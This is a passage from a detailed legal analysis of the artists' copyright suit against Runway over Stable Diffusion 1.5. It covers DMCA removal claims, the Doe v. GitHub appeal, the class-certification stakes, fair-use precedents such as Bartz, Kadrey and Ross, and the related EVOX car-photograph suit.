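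Orrick dismissed this claim because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their works. In January 2024 Judge Jon Tigar, of the same court, had held in a case against GitHub that a removal claim requires an identical copy of the work. The reasoning is that someone who makes a different work and leaves off the original author's name has not removed anything. Orrick agreed with Tigar, though he acknowledged that the law was unsettled and that a federal court in Texas had rejected the requirement.

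The artists had argued that the statute doesn't mention identical copies, and that courts had adopted the requirement by citing earlier decisions that never discussed it. They also said they met the requirement anyway, because the pictures Runway downloaded were exact copies and training stripped the information from those copies. Orrick looked only at what the model generates, so he didn't fully answer the second argument. He also dismissed count 13 with prejudice, although this was the artists' first complaint against Runway and they had asked for a chance to amend it.

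### The appeal in the GitHub case

Tigar's ruling went to the Ninth Circuit, where the question was whether section 1202(b) imposes an "identicality" requirement, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The case concerned Copilot, a code-writing tool trained on code from GitHub. Programmers complained that it reproduced their code without the attached names and licence terms. Their lawyers included Joseph Saveri and Matthew Butterick, who also represent the artists.

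The programmers lost on 16 September 2026. Judge Eric Miller wrote for the panel in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, and does not "remove or alter" it from a copy of an existing work. The programmers had stronger facts than the artists, because their complaint included examples of "essentially verbatim" copies of their code. Since near-verbatim output didn't save their claim, pictures that only resemble the artists' work are unlikely to save count 13.

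The panel did not consider the programmers' "input" theory because the programmers had forfeited it. That theory was presumably that the companies removed the information while preparing or using the training data. The artists made a similar-sounding argument to Orrick in 2024, that exact copies lost their signatures during training. They may therefore be able to use it if they ever appeal the dismissal of count 13, but they would still have to show that Runway removed the information and had the required knowledge and intent.

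### Names and reputations

In Count 14, unjust enrichment, the artists alleged that Runway had profited unfairly at their expense. They sought its profits and a constructive trust over everything created with its models, meaning Runway would hold those assets for the artists' benefit. But section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", a state-law claim if it concerns the kind of material that copyright covers and asserts rights equivalent to those of a copyright owner. To avoid preemption, the claim needs an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

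The artists said their extra element was the use of their names and reputations. People could type an artist's name and get pictures in that artist's style, so Runway was profiting from the artists themselves as well as from their pictures. This is a plausible way to distinguish the claim from copyright, but Orrick found that the claim in the complaint was about using their works to train, develop and promote the models. He dismissed count 14 and gave the artists "one last" chance to plead a version that copyright law doesn't preempt.

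By December 2024 the artists were no longer pursuing the claim against Runway, so those without registered copyrights had no claims left against the company.

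## The case since August 2024 and the fair use question

After the Second Amended Complaint of October 2024, only the claims of direct and induced infringement remained against Runway. According to MLex's *Artists file second amended US copyright complaint against Stability AI* (2024), the artists describe the defendants' products as "human intelligence and creative expression" copied from the internet, with "a new price tag". This rhetoric anticipates their answer to fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. They argue that the companies are selling a substitute for the artists' own work.

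The case then moved into discovery. The most useful evidence against Runway would be download records, training logs, bills for computing time and messages about why the company released version 1.5. Public coverage of discovery has mostly been about deadlines and gives little idea of what Runway has handed over. The law firm BakerHostetler listed 13 March 2026 as the deadline for fact discovery, though Judge Orrick may have extended it.

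On 28 September 2026, Orrick granted the artists' request for more time, over Stability's opposition, and moved the summary judgment hearing, previously set for 17 February 2027, to 29 September 2027. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) calls this an extension of roughly three months, but the dates are more than seven months apart, so there may have been another order in between.

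| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2026 | Opening expert reports |
| 25 January 2027 | Responsive expert reports |
| 11 March 2027 | Reply expert reports |
| 12 April 2027 | Expert discovery closes |
| 17 June 2027 | Motions for class certification and summary judgment |
| 29 July 2027 | Oppositions to those motions |
| 3 September 2027 | Replies |
| 29 September 2027 | Hearing on both motions |

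Orrick has set no trial date. He wrote, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances", and on 6 October he refused to allow more time for contention interrogatories, even though the parties had agreed to it. These written questions make a party state the facts behind its position, and would be an obvious way to ask Runway who it believes trained version 1.5.

### What a class would change

To sue for damages on behalf of a class, the artists must show that questions common to its members outweigh individual ones. The training theory suits a class fairly well, because every owner would rely on the same download of the same dataset. Identifying the owners would be harder, since LAION-5B lists web addresses rather than copyright holders. The model theory is poorly suited to a class because Stable Diffusion has memorised some pictures and apparently not others, so the answer could differ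 for each work.

Certification would also greatly increase the money at stake. The Copyright Act allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each eligible work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If a court treated each of the six artists' 29 registrations as one work, Runway would face at most $4.35 million. For a class with a million eligible works, the minimum would be $750 million.

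### Three uses of the same pictures

Runway would have to prove fair use, because it is a defence. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for a judge to weigh:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the defendant used
- the effect on the work's value or potential market

Under the purpose factor, courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose instead of replacing the original. The Supreme Court tightened this test in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). The foundation had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine, and the Court held that this use served substantially the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from. The Court ruled only on that licence. Under the same approach, a court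 would separately assess Runway's alleged copying, its free release of the model and its paid product.

Copying for training is the easiest of these for Runway to defend. It can argue that it used the pictures to adjust the model's parameters, not to show them to anyone. The second factor favours the artists because drawings and paintings are highly creative, although the artists had already published the works online. Copying whole pictures seems to count against a company under the third factor, but courts often accept it when a legitimate purpose requires it. Most of the argument is therefore about purpose and market harm.

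Runway needs a fair use defence for the free release only if the model theory is right. If it is, the release is harder to justify than the training, because Runway distributed copies to the public that it can't recall. Runway could still argue that any memorised pictures were a tiny part of what it released. Charging nothing for the model helps its defence a little, though a popular free model can also advertise a company's paid services.

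AI Magic Tools, the paid product, is closest to the artists' own business, since people used it to get pictures. Charging for it doesn't rule out fair use. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of a Roy Orbison song, the Supreme Court held that the more transformative a work is, the less its commercial purpose counts against fair use. But after *Warhol*, Runway can't rely only on the generated pictures being new.

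### What helps Runway

In June 2025, two judges on Orrick's court ruled for AI developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train its language models was fair use. He let the authors' claims over pirated copies go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic* quotes his statement that Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library". The company later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

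Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey*. He had dismissed the plaintiffs' claim about the models themselves in 2023. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found the training highly transformative, so the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm, and that they had no evidence of it.

The piracy problem that cost Anthropic so much doesn't arise in the same way for Runway, because the artists don't accuse it of building a library from pirate sites. LAION's list points to pictures on ordinary websites. The artists can cite LAION's advice to use the dataset only for academic research. But LAION didn't own the pictures, so its advice is better evidence of how careful Runway was than of what copyright law allowed.

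Older Ninth Circuit decisions give Runway support that Orrick can't simply disregard. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the court held that search engines could copy whole images to make thumbnails, because a thumbnail helps people find a picture and doesn't take its place. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), it allowed a company to copy entire video games to learn how to make compatible ones. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues, in a brief for the writers and publishers suing OpenAI in New York, that both lines of cases are distinguishable from AI training. That argument is easier to make about the search engine cases, because a thumbnail leads a user to the original, whereas a generated illustration may leave nobody needing it.

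In October 2026, Runway and Midjourney submitted a proposed 35-page brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft in that New York litigation. They argue that generative AI drives human creativity rather than diminishing it, and that its public benefits strongly favor fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). At the end of October, Judge Sidney Stein had not decided whether to accept the brief.

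The US government has backed OpenAI too. It wants courts to separate internal training from public outputs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. That would help Runway with the training theory but not much with the release, which was public. The Department of Justice described its interest as whether developers may train models "on written works", so its filing is less useful in a case about pictures.

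### What helps the artists

The most promising part of *Kadrey* for the artists is Chhabria's view that a model could harm the market for books by flooding it with competing works, even if none of them copied a particular book. Critics call this harm "market dilution". Alsup rejected the theory, and it didn't help the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*. But Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use* says Chhabria gave future plaintiffs "a roadmap" for proving it.

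Law professor Matthew Sag agrees with the Justice Department that dilution is not a relevant harm. He also stresses that Chhabria's discussion wasn't necessary to the result and that neither side had briefed the question. These are good reasons for Orrick to be careful with the theory, but they don't make it wrong.

The market-harm argument seems stronger for pictures than for many books. Someone who wants a particular novel won't usually accept a generated one, but a firm that needs an image for a newsletter may not care who drew it. The artists can also point out that people typed artists' names to get pictures in their styles. They need evidence of harm, such as lost commissions or falling licence fees. Runway might answer that any harm came from version 1.4 or Midjourney and would have happened without version 1.5. That would be a weak answer, because under *Campbell* courts also ask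 what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread.

A claim for lost training fees looks weaker. The Copyright Alliance says that robust markets for AI training licences exist, but Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count the loss of such fees. The objection is that the argument is circular, because a copyright owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court must decide.

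On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, issued a ruling more helpful to the artists in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Ross had built an AI search engine for lawyers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, using thousands of headnotes, short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to judgments on its Westlaw service. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. The court upheld a ruling that copying 2,243 of them was not fair use.

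*Ross* is especially useful to the artists because it shows that a developer can lose on training alone. Ross lost even though its search engine returned only passages from judgments, which nobody owns, and showed users none of the headnotes. The artists' works are also far more creative than summaries of court rulings.

But the case against Ross was much easier to make than the case against Runway. Ross advertised its product against Westlaw, its executives hoped customers would switch, and some law firms did. Its system was also not generative, and Jahner (2026) noted this difference before the appeal hearing in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*. Runway sold a general tool for making pictures, which competes more clearly with illustrators as a group than with any one of the six artists.

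Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance thinks the Third Circuit's ruling is still bad news for developers (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use. In April, the same court had been more favorable to fair use, holding that a website was probably entitled to republish technical standards that had become part of building codes. That decision rested on the standards body's failure to prove market harm, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. This is another sign that the artists' chances depend heavily on market evidence.

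*Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Ross* don't bind Orrick, who must follow the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit but can disagree with other district judges and appeals courts. Based on the rulings so far, Runway has the better argument about training, unless the artists can produce the evidence of market harm that was missing in *Kadrey*.

More rulings may come before September 2027. In the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, also in California, the judge appeared open to fair use at a hearing on 21 October 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" at a later hearing. On 18 December, Judge Charles Breyer, another of Orrick's colleagues, will hear a dispute over books used to train Databricks' models, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing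 in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

Unlike those two cases, Getty's US suit against Stability is about pictures. In April 2026, another judge of the same court let most of it proceed over Stability's motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

### The car photographs, and who trained the model

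Runway faces other suits over training data. A New York judge has refused to dismiss a proposed class action that accuses it of wrongly scraping YouTube videos, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. That case concerns how Runway collected videos for its own video models, not Stable Diffusion 1.5.

A California case overlaps much more with *Andersen*. EVOX Productions, which photographs nearly every car model sold in the United States and licenses the pictures to dealers and websites, sued Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face on 2 July 2026. EVOX says in its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) that it found links to 103,957 of its photographs in LAION-2B-en, the English-language part of LAION-5B. It also alleges that the defendants' image generators reproduce its distinctive combination of camera height, car angle, soft shadows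 and grey reflections.

On 12 October, Stability, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the claims against them. PayAuthors reports that Stability called training a general-purpose image model fair use as a matter of law, and that Runway made similar arguments. It would be hard for a judge to rule that way without having seen any evidence. Alsup and Chhabria both ruled at summary judgment, and Chhabria's decision depended on the authors' failure to prove market harm. EVOX may have a better case on that point than the artists, because a dealer who needs a clean picture of a common car could plausibly generate one instead of paying for a licence.

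The defendants also say that EVOX sued too late. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022. EVOX anticipated this defense, saying it couldn't reasonably have discovered the copying until July 2023. If the three years run from discovery, as they generally do in the Ninth Circuit, that date puts EVOX's suit just within the deadline, and the court will have to decide whether EVOX should have looked sooner. Andersen found her own pictures by searching the LAION datasets before she sued in January 2023, which helps the defendants. Runway can't use this argument in *Andersen*, because the artists sued it 13 months after it released version 1.5. The court has scheduled a hearing on the EVOX motions for 11 January 2027.

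Runway's position on who trained the model could matter much more to the artists. PayAuthors reports that Runway and DeviantArt both told the court they did not train the model, and lists no such denial from Stability. That denial is consistent with Runway's 2024 concession, which covered only what the artists had alleged. But "the model" could mean Stable Diffusion as Stability first released it in August 2022, or it could include the further training that produced version 1.5.

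EVOX's evidence doesn't settle this. EVOX cites a statement on Runway's website that LDM-4, an image model that EVOX attributes to Runway, "was trained on the LAION database", but LDM-4 is not Stable Diffusion 1.5. EVOX also quotes Patrick Esser saying that Runway "released Stable Diffusion openly for everyone to use". He said this on 5 October 2022, about two weeks before version 1.5 came out, so he was presumably talking about an earlier version. He also credited Runway with releasing the model, which doesn't show that Runway trained it.

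If Runway can prove that someone else trained version 1.5, the artists will need evidence that Runway took part in the copying in some other way, such as by downloading the images. Without that evidence, they lose the training theory against Runway and have to rely on the release of the model, where *Bartz* and *Kadrey* help Runway least.
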